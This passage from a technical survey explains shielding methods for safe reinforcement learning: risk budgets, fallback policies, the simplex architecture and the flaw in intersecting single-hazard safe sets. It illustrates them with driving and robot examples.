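A pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It starts from the worst achievable probability of failure, which is 0.271 for the two gambles, and lowers this figure whenever the agent makes a cautious choice. Once the figure is within the limit, the shield permits any action. It blocks the first gamble because taking it would leave the worst case at 0.271. Skipping that gamble lowers the worst case to 0.19, so the shield then permits the second. A pessimistic shield is always safe but often too strict. At the fork it allows only safe actions, because it assumes that the agent would choose failure on the other side.

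A shield is saturated if it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. At the fork, one saturated shield allows failure on the left only, and another allows it on the right only. Others divide the risk, for example by letting the agent choose failure with probability 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general method for computing one exactly.

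Instead, the method works toward such a shield step by step, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. It goes through a log of past runs, which lists each choice the agent proposed and the history that led up to it. For each entry, it calculates the worst failure probability that the shield would permit if it also allowed that choice, and adds the choice if that probability stays within the limit. The order of the log matters, because a useless choice near the top can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a better one later.

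The shield can also grow while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it would again allow the reckless policy. A change made during a run that went left would allow failure there without accounting for failure allowed on the right, and vice versa.

### How the shields compare in simulation

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and the power management of a battery-powered device. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. On each model, they ran a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent and a random agent, each under three limits, for a total of 36 combinations.

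The original delta-shield blocked all risk in these tests, because every task had a policy with no risk. The tests therefore also included an additive version, which uses the difference between an action's risk and the lowest achievable risk instead of the ratio. With this version, the probability of failure exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the worst case, the greedy agent in the power-management task failed with probability 0.479 under a limit of 0.01, and the shield blocked none of its actions.

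The table gives results for the greedy agent. The last column is for a shield built from a log of one million steps. Percentages are the share of the agent's actions that each shield allowed.

| Task | Limit | Failure with no shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive delta-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.010 (79%) |
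| Power management | 0.2 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.097 (91%) |
| Drone, smaller map | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Drone, larger map | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) |

The shield built from a log stayed within the limit every time and usually gave the agent much more freedom than the zero-risk shield. But on the larger drone map, the additive delta-shield allowed more actions and led to fewer failures than the log-based shield, though nothing guaranteed that it would. For the random agent on the smaller map, the log gave no improvement over the zero-risk shield, probably because random histories rarely repeat. A version that did not use history allowed 81% of actions there, instead of 72%, under a limit of 0.2. The optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive delta-shield, and the pessimistic shield was as strict as its definition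 suggests.

Speed was not a problem, since even the version that grew between runs handled at least 700 decisions a second. The main drawbacks are the amount of data and the need for an exact model of the environment.

### Carrying a risk budget in the state

The fork defeats a shield because the agent never has to reveal how it would act on the other side. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make it commit in advance. They add a number q to the state, the risk budget, which is the probability of failure that the agent may still spend. At each step the agent chooses an action and also a budget q(s′) for every state that might come next. The choice must meet two conditions:

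- the average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q;
- each new budget q(s′) is at least R(s′), the lowest achievable risk from that state.

At the fork, an agent with a risk budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse. It can also assign 0.5 to each side, and may then choose failure half the time on either side. Every policy that respects the limit is available, but the agent must divide the risk between the two sides before chance decides which way it goes.

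The budget also stops the agent in the earlier illustration from staying forever. Suppose the agent starts with a budget of 0.0001. A crash uses up a budget of 1, so staying once leaves (0.0001 − 0.00005) / 0.99995, or just over 0.00005, for the runs that survive. Staying a second time leaves about 0.0000000025. The agent cannot simply stay a third time, and its total risk is just under 0.0001.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy whose choices depend only on the state and the budget keeps the probability of failure within the initial budget. They also prove that the best such policy earns as much reward as any policy that respects the limit, if the values of R are exact. If R is approximate, its reward approaches this optimum as the approximation improves, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

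Any error in the approximation must be on the high side, but ordinary value iteration underestimates the probability of failure because it starts at zero for every non-failure state and works upwards. For example, if an agent crashes with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise stays in the same state, the true probability of an eventual crash is 1, but the estimate after 100 rounds is only 0.63. Bouton and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the probability of success instead. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version of value iteration that also approaches the probability of failure from above, which gives an upper bound.

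The method needs a finite model with known probabilities for everything relevant to safety, though the rewards can be unknown. In tests on media streaming, several grid worlds and a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states, the agents stayed within their limits throughout training. They learned somewhat more slowly than unrestricted agents, and much more slowly on a task where the direct route led through lava and the agent had to find a safer one.

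### Setting a budget for each step

Choosing a budget for every possible next state makes the agent's decision complicated. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, avoid this by fixing a separate budget for each step in advance. At step t, the shield calculates the probability of failure if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows a fallback policy for the rest of the run. If this is below the step's budget εₜ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy acts. The budgets must add up to no more than the total limit ε. For a run of T steps, each budget can be ε/T. For a run of unlimited length, they can shrink over time, for example as

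εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²),

which adds up to exactly ε over infinitely many steps. With a limit of 0.0001, the first budget is about 0.000061 and the second about 0.000015. The agent in the staying example could therefore stay once, compared with twice under the augmented state.

Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk is at most ε if the fallback policy's own risk at the start is below ε. Their proof leaves out the risk that the fallback policy incurs before the learner first acts. Suppose ε is 10% and the run has two steps, with a budget of 5% each. At the first step, every action carries a 9% risk of failure, so the shield rejects the learner's choice and the fallback policy takes the 9% risk. At the second step, the fallback policy has a safe action, but the learner proposes one with a risk of 4.9%, which is within the budget. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.049, or about 13.5%.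 The correct bound, from the bookkeeping earlier in this section, is the fallback policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the budgets. A designer can restore the guarantee by making the budgets add up to ε minus the starting risk. If the fallback policy has no risk at the start, the original statement holds.

The method has three modes, which require different amounts of knowledge. The first uses known transition probabilities, and its guarantee applies from the start of training. The second estimates the probabilities from experience. It assumes that the danger of an unsafe action shows up within a finite number of steps H, and it requires roughly (H/ε′)² visits to each state-action pair, multiplied by the number of states and a logarithmic factor. The tolerance ε′ must be smaller than the step's budget. With H = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, (H/ε′)² alone is 100 million. The third mode learns the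 risk directly, without a model, and its guarantee applies only after learning converges.

Dividing the risk equally among the steps is usually too cautious, because most steps need none of it. In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli keep a running budget, from which they subtract only the chance of failing at the current step. This wastes less of the allowed risk, but because the unused budget carries over, the budgets at each step can add up to more than the total, so the theorem no longer applies. The method can also exceed the limit when runs branch. Suppose the limit is 20%, half of all runs lead to a state with an unavoidable risk of 36%, and the other half lead to a state where the learner can choose an 18% risk. The risk at the start is only 18%, and nothing can fail at the branching point itself, so the budget is still 20% when the learner makes its choice. If it chooses the 18% risk,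 the total risk is 27%.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the known-model mode with the augmented-state shield on four tasks. The known-model mode, their simpler method, earned more reward on all four. In a colour-collecting grid world, it scored 26.3 against 19.0. The augmented-state shield can match the best policy in theory, but the agent must choose more budgets as the number of possible next states grows, which makes that policy harder to find. On the media-streaming task, the known-model mode may have earned more partly because it took more risk. It was safe in 95.1% of runs, slightly below the required 96%, while the augmented-state shield was safe in 99%. In the colour-collecting task, the augmented-state shield was safe in 98.5% of runs, below the required 99%. Both shortfalls were within about one margin of error.

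### A budget without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a risk budget when the environment is unknown. A neural network called a critic estimates the lowest future cost that the agent can achieve after each action. If the agent's proposed mixture of actions has an expected cost above the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate until the expected cost is within the budget.

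The guarantee is weaker in two ways. It limits the expected cost of a run instead of the probability of failure, and it counts later costs for less than earlier ones by a factor γ per step. It also depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error over all states and actions is Δ, the expected cost can exceed the initial budget by up to

2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 means the agent can exceed its budget by 10, which would double a budget of 10. Early in training the error is unknown and may be large, particularly in states the agent has rarely visited. The proof that the shield preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments, where the agent does not have to divide its budget among several possible next states.

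The tests covered six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each and a limit on average cost of 10 or 5. On two tasks with a speed limit, the method stayed within the cost limit throughout training. On two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary, it stayed within the limit after a few early steps. On the other two, which involved reaching a goal while avoiding hazards, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread between training runs crossed it. The only competing method that was safe on those two tasks earned almost no reward.

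## What to do when no action is certified safe

A threshold or a risk budget determines which actions a shield blocks. When the shield blocks all of them, the car still has to do something, since even coasting is an action.

### Why the safe action set can be empty

The induction for zero tolerated risk showed that the safe action set is never empty inside a true controlled invariant set. If no action is certified, either the shield's set was never invariant or the system has left it. This can happen in several ways, which affect the guarantee differently.

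When actions are certified against a probability threshold, reaching a state with no certified action is part of normal operation. Suppose that after some action a pedestrian steps into the road with probability 0.00015, and that the best response then avoids a collision half the time. The action is safe with probability 0.999925, which is above the threshold of 0.9999 that Bouton and colleagues use, so the verifier certifies it. If the pedestrian does step out, no action comes near the threshold. The verifier's calculation already includes this possibility, but it assumes that the car then responds as well as it can. If the fallback action works only one time in ten, the risk of the original action is 0.000135, and the verifier should not have certified it.

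An approximate safe set can also contain states with no safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) computes the unsafe states for adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a set time gap. The computation runs in rounds. Round k adds every state from which the leading car could force a violation within k steps, whatever the following car does. If the rounds continue forever, every remaining state has a safe action. The paper stops after 10 rounds, which cover 5 seconds of driving. There were no violations in training, but the guarantee holds only if later rounds would add no more unsafe states.

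In the example of the car and the wall, the safe action set can become empty because the verifier checks only 5 seconds ahead. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 112.5 m to stop, so it cannot avoid hitting a wall 105 m away. The verifier still accepts this state, because under full braking the car covers only 100 m in the next 5 seconds. Half a second later, the car is 90.5 m from the wall at 28 m/s. Another half second of full braking would bring it to 77 m at 26 m/s, and from there it would hit the wall within 5 seconds even if it kept braking fully. The safe action set is therefore empty half a second after the verifier accepted the first state.

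A verifier that runs out of computing time, or checks only a short list of candidate actions, may certify nothing even though a safe action exists. Safety then depends on whether the fallback is one of the safe actions. The safe sets for separate hazards may also have no action in common, even if each set is correct for its own hazard.

Finally, the real world may depart from the model. If the shield tolerates no risk and its safe set is truly invariant, an empty safe action set proves that some assumption has failed, but this proof can come late. In the earlier example of a wet road, where the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4, the safe action set becomes empty when the car is 6.1 m from the wall at 7.5 m/s. By then the crash has been unavoidable for over a second. No fallback can guarantee safety at that point, and the car can only limit the damage.

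### Braking, the safest action or a prepared policy

Bouton and colleagues use two fallback rules. Their general algorithm takes the action with the highest probability of safety. In the left turn with both another car and a pedestrian, however, the controlled car brakes hard, which they describe as "always safe in the scenario of interest" without proving it. They probably switched rules because they solved the two hazards separately. Braking may be the safest action in the pedestrian table and accelerating the safest in the table for the other car, and neither table contains the probability of avoiding both hazards.

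A second paper by Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, solved the joint model that the first paper had avoided. The solution gives each action a single probability of staying safe, and the car takes the action with the highest probability when none passes the threshold. If the model is right, this rule minimizes the probability of failure. Under the previous section's method of counting risk, the safest action is the only fallback that adds no extra risk.

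The rule cannot choose between actions when a crash is certain. For the car 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, all four actions have a safety probability of zero, yet the car would hit the wall at 2 m/s if it braked hard and at 12.2 m/s if it accelerated. A program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list might make the car accelerate. The designer needs a second criterion, such as the expected speed of impact.

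Both rules choose a response after the trouble has started. A safer design never takes an action unless a fallback policy, a complete rule for continuing safely, will still work afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives a simple version for systems with known, deterministic behaviour. It calls a state recoverable if the fallback policy can bring the system within N steps, without a failure on the way, to a state where it can safely remain, such as a standstill. Before each step, the shield predicts which state the learner's action would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it takes the fallback policy's next action.

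The proof is another induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable.

- If the shield lets the learner's action through, the next state is recoverable, because the shield has just checked it.
- If the shield uses the fallback action, the next state is also recoverable, because it lies on the safe route that made the current state recoverable. If the system has already reached a state where it can remain, the fallback policy keeps it there.

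So a run that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, none of which is a failure. A safe action is always available, because the fallback action is itself certified.

The recoverable states form a controlled invariant set, but not necessarily the largest one. If the fallback policy brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², a car at 10 m/s is recoverable only from 25 m away instead of 12.5 m, and the learner has to slow down much earlier. A poor fallback policy reduces performance but not safety, because the shield simulates the whole recovery manoeuvre before relying on it. Bastani can therefore use a neural network for the manoeuvre. The simulation takes at most N steps, and if it hasn't confirmed recovery by then, the shield can treat the state as unrecoverable.

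Bastani tested this on a cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. He trained the policies on 200-step runs and tested them on 1,000-step runs. Without a shield, the policy still moved the cart well, but the pole was within its permitted angle in almost none of the states visited, compared with all of them when the shield was used. A version with no recovery manoeuvre, which could only hold the pole steady, was just as safe but hardly moved the cart. The guarantee was not quite exact, because the verification used a polynomial approximation of the equations of motion.

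If the outcome of an action is partly random, one simulated route is not enough to show that it is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the system's behaviour from data, along with how uncertain each prediction is. Its shield requires the fallback policy to succeed with at least a chosen probability at every step. Limiting the risk of a whole run still requires the accounting described in the previous section. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace any mixture of actions they cannot accept with one that their program computed in advance while constructing the safety proof.

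A prepared fallback policy can also help when there are several hazards, if the verifiers for all of them check the same policy.

### The simplex architecture

Control engineers used this arrangement, which they call the simplex architecture, long before anyone combined it with reinforcement learning. Crenshaw (2008) describes Lui Sha's 2001 paper on it, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A complicated controller with good performance runs the system, and a simple, trustworthy one takes over when necessary. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025), engineers originally wanted a safe way to test new controllers on critical systems and to update software while the system was running. A neural network poses the same problem as an untested update, since it may work very well but nobody can guarantee that it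 will.

The principle also works for ordinary software. A program can sort a list with a fast but unproven routine, check the result, and use a slow but proven routine if the list is out of order. A car cannot check the result and try again, so its monitor must use the test for recoverable states to hand over control while the simple controller can still succeed.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the learner. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it returns control once the system is safe and stable. Bastani returns control as soon as the learner's next action passes the test, so a robot that has started to slow down does not have to come to a complete stop. This wastes less time, but a learner that keeps proposing the same unsafe action can make the system alternate between the two controllers at the edge of the safe set.

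### When hard braking is safe

Hard braking is a sound fallback policy for a car under four conditions. The car must be able to stop before it reaches anything in its path, including anything that enters the path while it brakes. Vehicles behind it must also be able to stop in time. It must come to rest somewhere it can safely stay. Its brakes must be at least as strong as the model assumes.

The simulated left turn of Bouton and colleagues satisfies two of these conditions by construction. Nobody drives behind the car, since the only other vehicle comes from the cross street, and the brakes always deliver exactly 4 m/s². It is less clear that the other two conditions hold, because a car turning left crosses other lanes and may stop in one of them. The simulations had no collisions, which suggests that braking did little harm in this traffic, but the results do not include how often the car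 braked as a fallback.

A designer could settle the question by having the verifier evaluate hard braking as a policy. This would require a different safety formula, because the one in the study counts only runs that reach the goal, and a car that brakes and stays stopped never reaches it. The answer would also depend on who is considered responsible for a crash. Under the weaker goal that Krasowski and colleagues describe, which allows unavoidable crashes caused by others, the car could stop in a lane with moving traffic, be hit and still meet the specification.

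**A close follower.** Suppose two cars travel at 10 m/s with 5 m between them, and the driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², the gap has shrunk to 3 m when the driver behind starts to brake. It then closes at 4 m/s, and the cars collide 1.75 seconds after the front car began to brake. A gap of more than 10 m would have been enough. In general, if the follower brakes no harder than the car in front, the gap has to exceed

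vT + v²/(2B₂) − v²/(2B₁),

where v is the speed of both cars, T the reaction time, B₁ the deceleration of the front car and B₂ that of the follower. For a lorry that can brake at only 3 m/s², the required gap is 14.2 m.

If the obstacle ahead is 30 m away, moderate braking avoids both collisions, while hard braking causes one. At 2 m/s², the front car stops in 25 m. The follower starts braking at 4 m/s² one second later and matches the front car's speed two seconds after the front car began to brake, with 3 m to spare.

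Braking to a stop can cause a collision if it leaves the car in the path of crossing traffic. Suppose a turning car is moving at 5 m/s and needs another 6 m to clear a lane in which a second car is approaching at 15 m/s from 40 m away. If the turning car brakes hard, it stops after 3.1 m, still in the lane. If the second driver reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s², the second car needs 15 + 28.1 = 43.1 m to stop, so it hits the stationary car at 5 m/s. If the turning car instead accelerates at 2 m/s², it clears the lane in one second, while the second car needs at least 2.7 seconds to arrive.

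If the verifier assumes braking at 4 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3 m/s², a car that starts to brake at the calculated stopping distance from an obstacle will hit it at half its original speed. Braking is still the right action, but the car needed to start earlier.

Wet roads cause an additional problem in a turn, because tyres use the same grip to brake and to steer. A car turning with a radius of 10 m at 5 m/s needs 5²/10 = 2.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the tyres can provide 3 m/s² in total, the car can initially brake at only √(3² − 2.5²), or about 1.7 m/s². If it brakes harder, it will slide off its path, but in the model of Bouton and colleagues the car stays on a fixed path.

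Braking can break a safety rule even when there is no risk of a collision. Li and colleagues require the following car to stay between one and two seconds behind the leader. At 10 m/s and 19 m behind, the time gap is 1.9 seconds. Half a second of braking at 3 m/s², the hardest they allow, lowers the car's speed to 8.5 m/s and raises the time gap to about 2.3 seconds, which is over the two-second limit.

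### Fallbacks that also make progress

A fallback policy designed only for safety can prevent an agent from doing its job. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that stops in front of an obstacle when it could steer around it. The paper's shield keeps Bastani's test for recoverable states but adds a planner. When the test rejects the learner's action, the planner looks five steps ahead for the action sequence with the highest expected return among those that visit only recoverable states. If it finds none, the agent uses the original fallback policy, so the safety proof still holds.

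On eight tasks with moving obstacles, the new shield intervened about 21 times per run on average, compared with 90 for the original. The difference was largest in a task where the robot had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. There the original fallback kept pushing the robot back out, and most robots never got past the first wall. In some tasks, interventions became more frequent during training, as the learner headed more directly for the goal and met more obstacles.

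The planner requires an exact, deterministic model. It also took 0.4 seconds per decision in unoptimised code. A car at 10 m/s travels 4 m in that time, so it would have to start its ordinary fallback while the planner worked, or the planner would have to plan from the car's predicted position.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that intervenes earlier, by checking whether the learned policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it does not, the shield copies the learner's table of expected returns for the nearby states and updates the copy by simulating moves with the shield switched on. The agent then picks the action with the highest updated value, apart from occasional random choices that help it escape loops. The shield checks the final choice again, so a poor prediction cannot cause a collision, though it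 can waste time.

Jin and colleagues tested the predictive shield in two small grid worlds that changed after training. In one, new obstacles blocked the path the agent had learned. A simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping left the agent stuck forever. With the predictive shield at N = 1, the agent took a detour that was on average 6% longer than the best route. In the other world, a gate on the learned path stayed closed until the third step. The simple shield did better here because the agent waited at the gate and took the shortest route once it opened, while the predictive shield's routes were about 6% longer. Jin and colleagues note that the detour would have been better if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later.

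Their shield chooses among safe actions and assumes a safe fallback controller already exists. It can therefore make emergencies rarer, but it cannot find a safe action when there is none. Moving obstacles are also difficult, because an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of either grid.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose an ordered list of fallbacks for robots, which they call a ladder:

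1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre verified in advance for every state in which the robot is meant to operate.
2. Reverse along the recent path to the last state that had an acceptable action.
3. Plan again, with more candidate actions and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a human to take over by remote control.

Before each action, the shield checks that the robot can still make the verified stop afterwards, which is the same condition as in Bastani's proof. This makes the stop, the first step of the ladder, available whenever the model holds. The third step is to check a larger selection of actions. The robot considers only 8 or 16 candidates at a time, so a larger selection may contain a safe action even when the shield rejects all the initial candidates.

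The robot is supposed to try the ladder's steps in order until one succeeds, but if stopping always succeeds, it never reaches the second step. The designer has to define success as getting back to a state with an acceptable action, so that stopping only gives the robot time to try the other steps. Reversing also needs its own check, since somebody may have moved into the space behind the robot. A ladder that begins with a stop suits a slow indoor robot better than a car in the middle of a junction.

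Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a robot uses each step of the ladder along with its collision rate, because a robot can avoid collisions simply by stopping all the time. Their own results, from 600 simulated runs of each system, show why both figures matter:

| System | Tasks completed | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the robot got stuck | Fallback rate |
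|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Shield and learned ranking of actions | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The shield alone prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often. Adding a learned ranking of the permitted actions reduced the fallback rate and how often the robot got stuck. Even then, about 18 of the 600 runs included a collision. Zhong and colleagues claim only that the robot obeys the constraints in its model, which does not rule out every collision.

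### Fallback steps in the training data

When the shield overrides the learner, the designer has to decide whether to record the proposed action or the executed one. Many algorithms learn a value Q(s, a), an estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. Suppose the car is 14 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the learner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², and the shield brakes at 4 m/s² instead.

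When a shield overrides a proposed action, Li and colleagues credit the result to the proposed action, one of the two options that Alshiekh and colleagues discussed. If a car proposes accelerating and the shield makes it brake, the car records the value of braking as the value of accelerating, which would be dangerous if it drove without a shield. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the learner's value estimates use the executed action. The record is then accurate with or without a shield, but nothing in it discourages the learner from proposing acceleration again.

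Banerjee and colleagues store two records. One pairs the rejected action with a large penalty and no next state, and the other pairs the executed action with its real reward and outcome. The learner thus gets accurate information about braking, and the penalty discourages it from proposing acceleration. Krasowski and colleagues also found that penalizing each intervention improved training in experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. However, if the verifier is too cautious, the penalty will teach the learner to avoid actions that are in fact safe.

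The update rule needs similar care. Q-learning adjusts its estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In a shielded system, that should be the best certified action:

r + γ · max over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′).

Suppose braking is worth 0.6 in the next state. The network has no data on accelerating there, so it extrapolates from states further from the wall and estimates a value of 0.9. If the maximum included uncertified actions, the update would use 0.9 and overvalue approaching the wall. If no action in the next state is certified safe, the update should use the value of the fallback action, since the car will take that action.

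Even with correct updates, value estimates tend to be poor in states that the car encounters only under the fallback. The car visits these states rarely and takes only the fallback action there, so the network has to extrapolate the values of the other actions from different situations. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the policy reliable anyway, because the car does not use the learner's estimates in those states.

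These guesses start to matter when the learner regains control. A car that has braked to a stop halfway through a left turn may soon have several certified actions again, and it will choose between them using estimates based on very little experience. If the shield allows no risk, a bad choice only wastes time. If the shield allows risk up to a probability threshold, a bad choice can also use up some of that allowance for no benefit. Shields that choose a recovery by expected return depend on these estimates even more. Early in training, some of Banerjee and colleagues' robots got through the first rotating wall with the planner's help but got stuck at the second because their value estimates there were still poor.

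One remedy is to start some training runs in these states. Bastani trains the recovery manoeuvre in a similar way, running the learned policy for a random number of steps and starting the training from the state it reaches. A designer could likewise start the learner's runs from states in which the fallback returns control, such as a standstill in the middle of the junction with traffic approaching.

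## Why intersecting single-hazard safe sets goes wrong

For the left turn, Bouton and colleagues computed a separate table of safety probabilities for each hazard and allowed only the actions that passed the threshold in both tables. This shortcut can make the car wait for no reason, and it can certify an action that makes a collision certain.

### The minimum rule

Let P_car(s, a) be the highest achievable probability of completing the turn safely after action a when the other car is the only hazard, and let P_ped(s, a) be the same for the pedestrian. Both numbers exceed the threshold exactly when the lower one does, so the intersection of the two safe action sets is

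A(s) = {a : min(P_car(s, a), P_ped(s, a)) > 0.9999}.

For example, an action that scores 0.99995 for the car and 0.9997 for the pedestrian has a minimum of 0.9997, and the verifier blocks it.

In their follow-up paper, Bouton and colleagues write out the minimum rule. They solve a joint model of one car, one pedestrian and one fixed obstacle. For a busier junction, they form every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, and give each action the lowest probability it has in any of them. Three cars, two pedestrians and one obstacle make six combinations, not counting the extra car and pedestrian that they always assume may be out of sight. None of the combinations contains two cars, so the calculation cannot account for cases where avoiding one car means hitting another.

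### Lost efficiency

Bouton and colleagues call intersecting the safe sets suboptimal because it ignores how the other car and the pedestrian affect each other. When the other car gives way to the pedestrian, it opens a gap for the turning car, and neither single-hazard model includes that gap.

Suppose the self-driving car is waiting to turn and must travel 12 m to clear the other car's path. Accelerating from a standstill at 2 m/s², it needs about 3.5 seconds. The other car is 30 m from the point where the paths cross and is moving at 10 m/s, so it would arrive in 3 seconds. If no other road users are present, the car-only table rightly blocks the turn.

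Now suppose a pedestrian has just stepped onto a crossing 10 m before that point, away from the self-driving car's route, and needs 7 seconds to get across. The other car brakes at 2.5 m/s², stops at the crossing after 4 seconds and waits 3 more. If it then accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches the point where the paths cross about 10.2 seconds after the start. The self-driving car could have set off immediately and cleared the path with more than 6 seconds to spare.

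Intersecting the safe sets blocks the turn for the whole 7 seconds. The car-only model leaves out the pedestrian, so it assumes the other car could set off at any moment, even while it is standing at the crossing. From a standstill 10 m away, the car could arrive in 3.2 seconds, slightly less than the turn takes. By the time the pedestrian has left, the other car really is about to move, and there is no longer a gap to turn through.

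This is why the follow-up paper puts a car and a pedestrian in the same model. Neither paper compares the joint model with the intersection on the same scene, so the size of the delay in their traffic is unknown.

Ignoring the interaction can also make the verifier too optimistic. If the self-driving car is close behind the other car, a model without pedestrians predicts that the other car will keep going, when in fact it is about to brake.

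### Lost safety

The second defect is more serious and would remain even if the car and the pedestrian ignored each other. Each single-hazard probability is calculated on the assumption that the self-driving car will continue in the best way for that hazard. The best continuation for one hazard may be the worst for another, and the self-driving car can follow only one.

A small example has three states: outside, inside and finished. From outside, the agent can wait there or enter. From inside, it can go left or right, and either action takes it to the finish unless a hazard hits it on the way. Hazard 1 hits the agent if it goes right, and hazard 2 hits it if it goes left. For each action, the table shows the highest achievable probability of never colliding.

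| State and action | Hazard 1 alone | Hazard 2 alone | Lower of the two | Both hazards together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside, enter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inside, left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside, right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Entering scores 1 for hazard 1 because the agent could go left afterwards, and 1 for hazard 2 because it could go right. The minimum of the two scores is 1, so the verifier certifies entering at any threshold below 1. Once the agent is inside, the safe action set is empty and no fallback action can prevent a collision.

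The error comes from doing two operations in the wrong order. The intersection finds the best policy for each hazard and then takes the lowest score. A correct calculation has to fix one policy before it looks at the hazards. If Pᵢ(π) is the probability that policy π avoids hazard i, then

min over i of [max over π of Pᵢ(π)] ≥ max over π of [min over i of Pᵢ(π)].

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Even the right side can be too high, because it uses only the worst single hazard, and the probability of avoiding all the hazards may be lower.

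Ordinary traffic can produce the same trap. Suppose the self-driving car is 4.5 m long and is moving at 5 m/s, with its front bumper 4 m short of a 3.5 m wide lane it has to cross. A second car is approaching in that lane at 15 m/s from 40 m away. A pedestrian crossing begins 2.5 m beyond the lane, and somebody will be in the self-driving car's path there for the next 5 seconds. The space between the lane and the crossing is too short for the car to wait there.

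With decisions every half second, the table for the second car certifies all four accelerations, because after any of them the self-driving car can still stop short of the lane or get across in time. The table for the pedestrian also certifies all four, because the self-driving car can still stop before the crossing. The intersection of the two safe sets therefore allows all four accelerations.

If the car keeps its speed for half a second, its bumper is then 1.5 m short of the lane, but it needs 3.1 m to stop, so it will end up in the lane. If it stops there, the second car hits it, because that driver is 32.5 m away and needs 43.1 m to stop, including a one-second reaction time. If it drives on to clear the lane, it hits the pedestrian. Of the four actions that the intersection of the safe sets allows, only braking at 4 m/s² is safe. Braking at 2 m/s² would leave the bumper at least 25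 cm inside the lane.

Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with both hazards present, and even an agent that picked actions at random from the intersection of the two safe sets had no collisions. Such traps must have been rare in that traffic, or the car must have escaped them by braking hard. The result could differ at a junction with faster traffic or a shorter gap between lane and crossing.

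The follow-up paper also applies the minimum rule to the learner's estimates of future reward, and warns that this could be overly conservative in crowded scenes. For safety probabilities, a crowd makes the minimum more likely to be too optimistic, because each additional hazard brings another course of later actions that may conflict with the rest.

### The joint safe set lies inside the intersection

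Viability theory, which studies whether systems can stay within given limits, puts this in general form. The viability kernel of a set K is the set of states from which some policy keeps the system in K forever, so it is the largest controlled invariant set inside K. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a survey of ways to compute such sets, describes the kernel as the complement of the reachable set, here the states from which the system cannot avoid leaving K.

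Let K₁ be the states without a collision with hazard 1, and K₂ the states without a collision with hazard 2. Then

Viab(K₁ ∩ K₂) ⊆ Viab(K₁) ∩ Viab(K₂).

The left side is the joint safe set, and the right side is the intersection of the single-hazard safe sets. If a policy avoids both hazards from some state, it avoids each one, so the state belongs to both single-hazard sets. The reverse inclusion can fail because a state may require one policy to avoid hazard 1 and a different policy to avoid hazard 2. In the three-state example, "inside" belongs to both single-hazard sets but not to the joint one.

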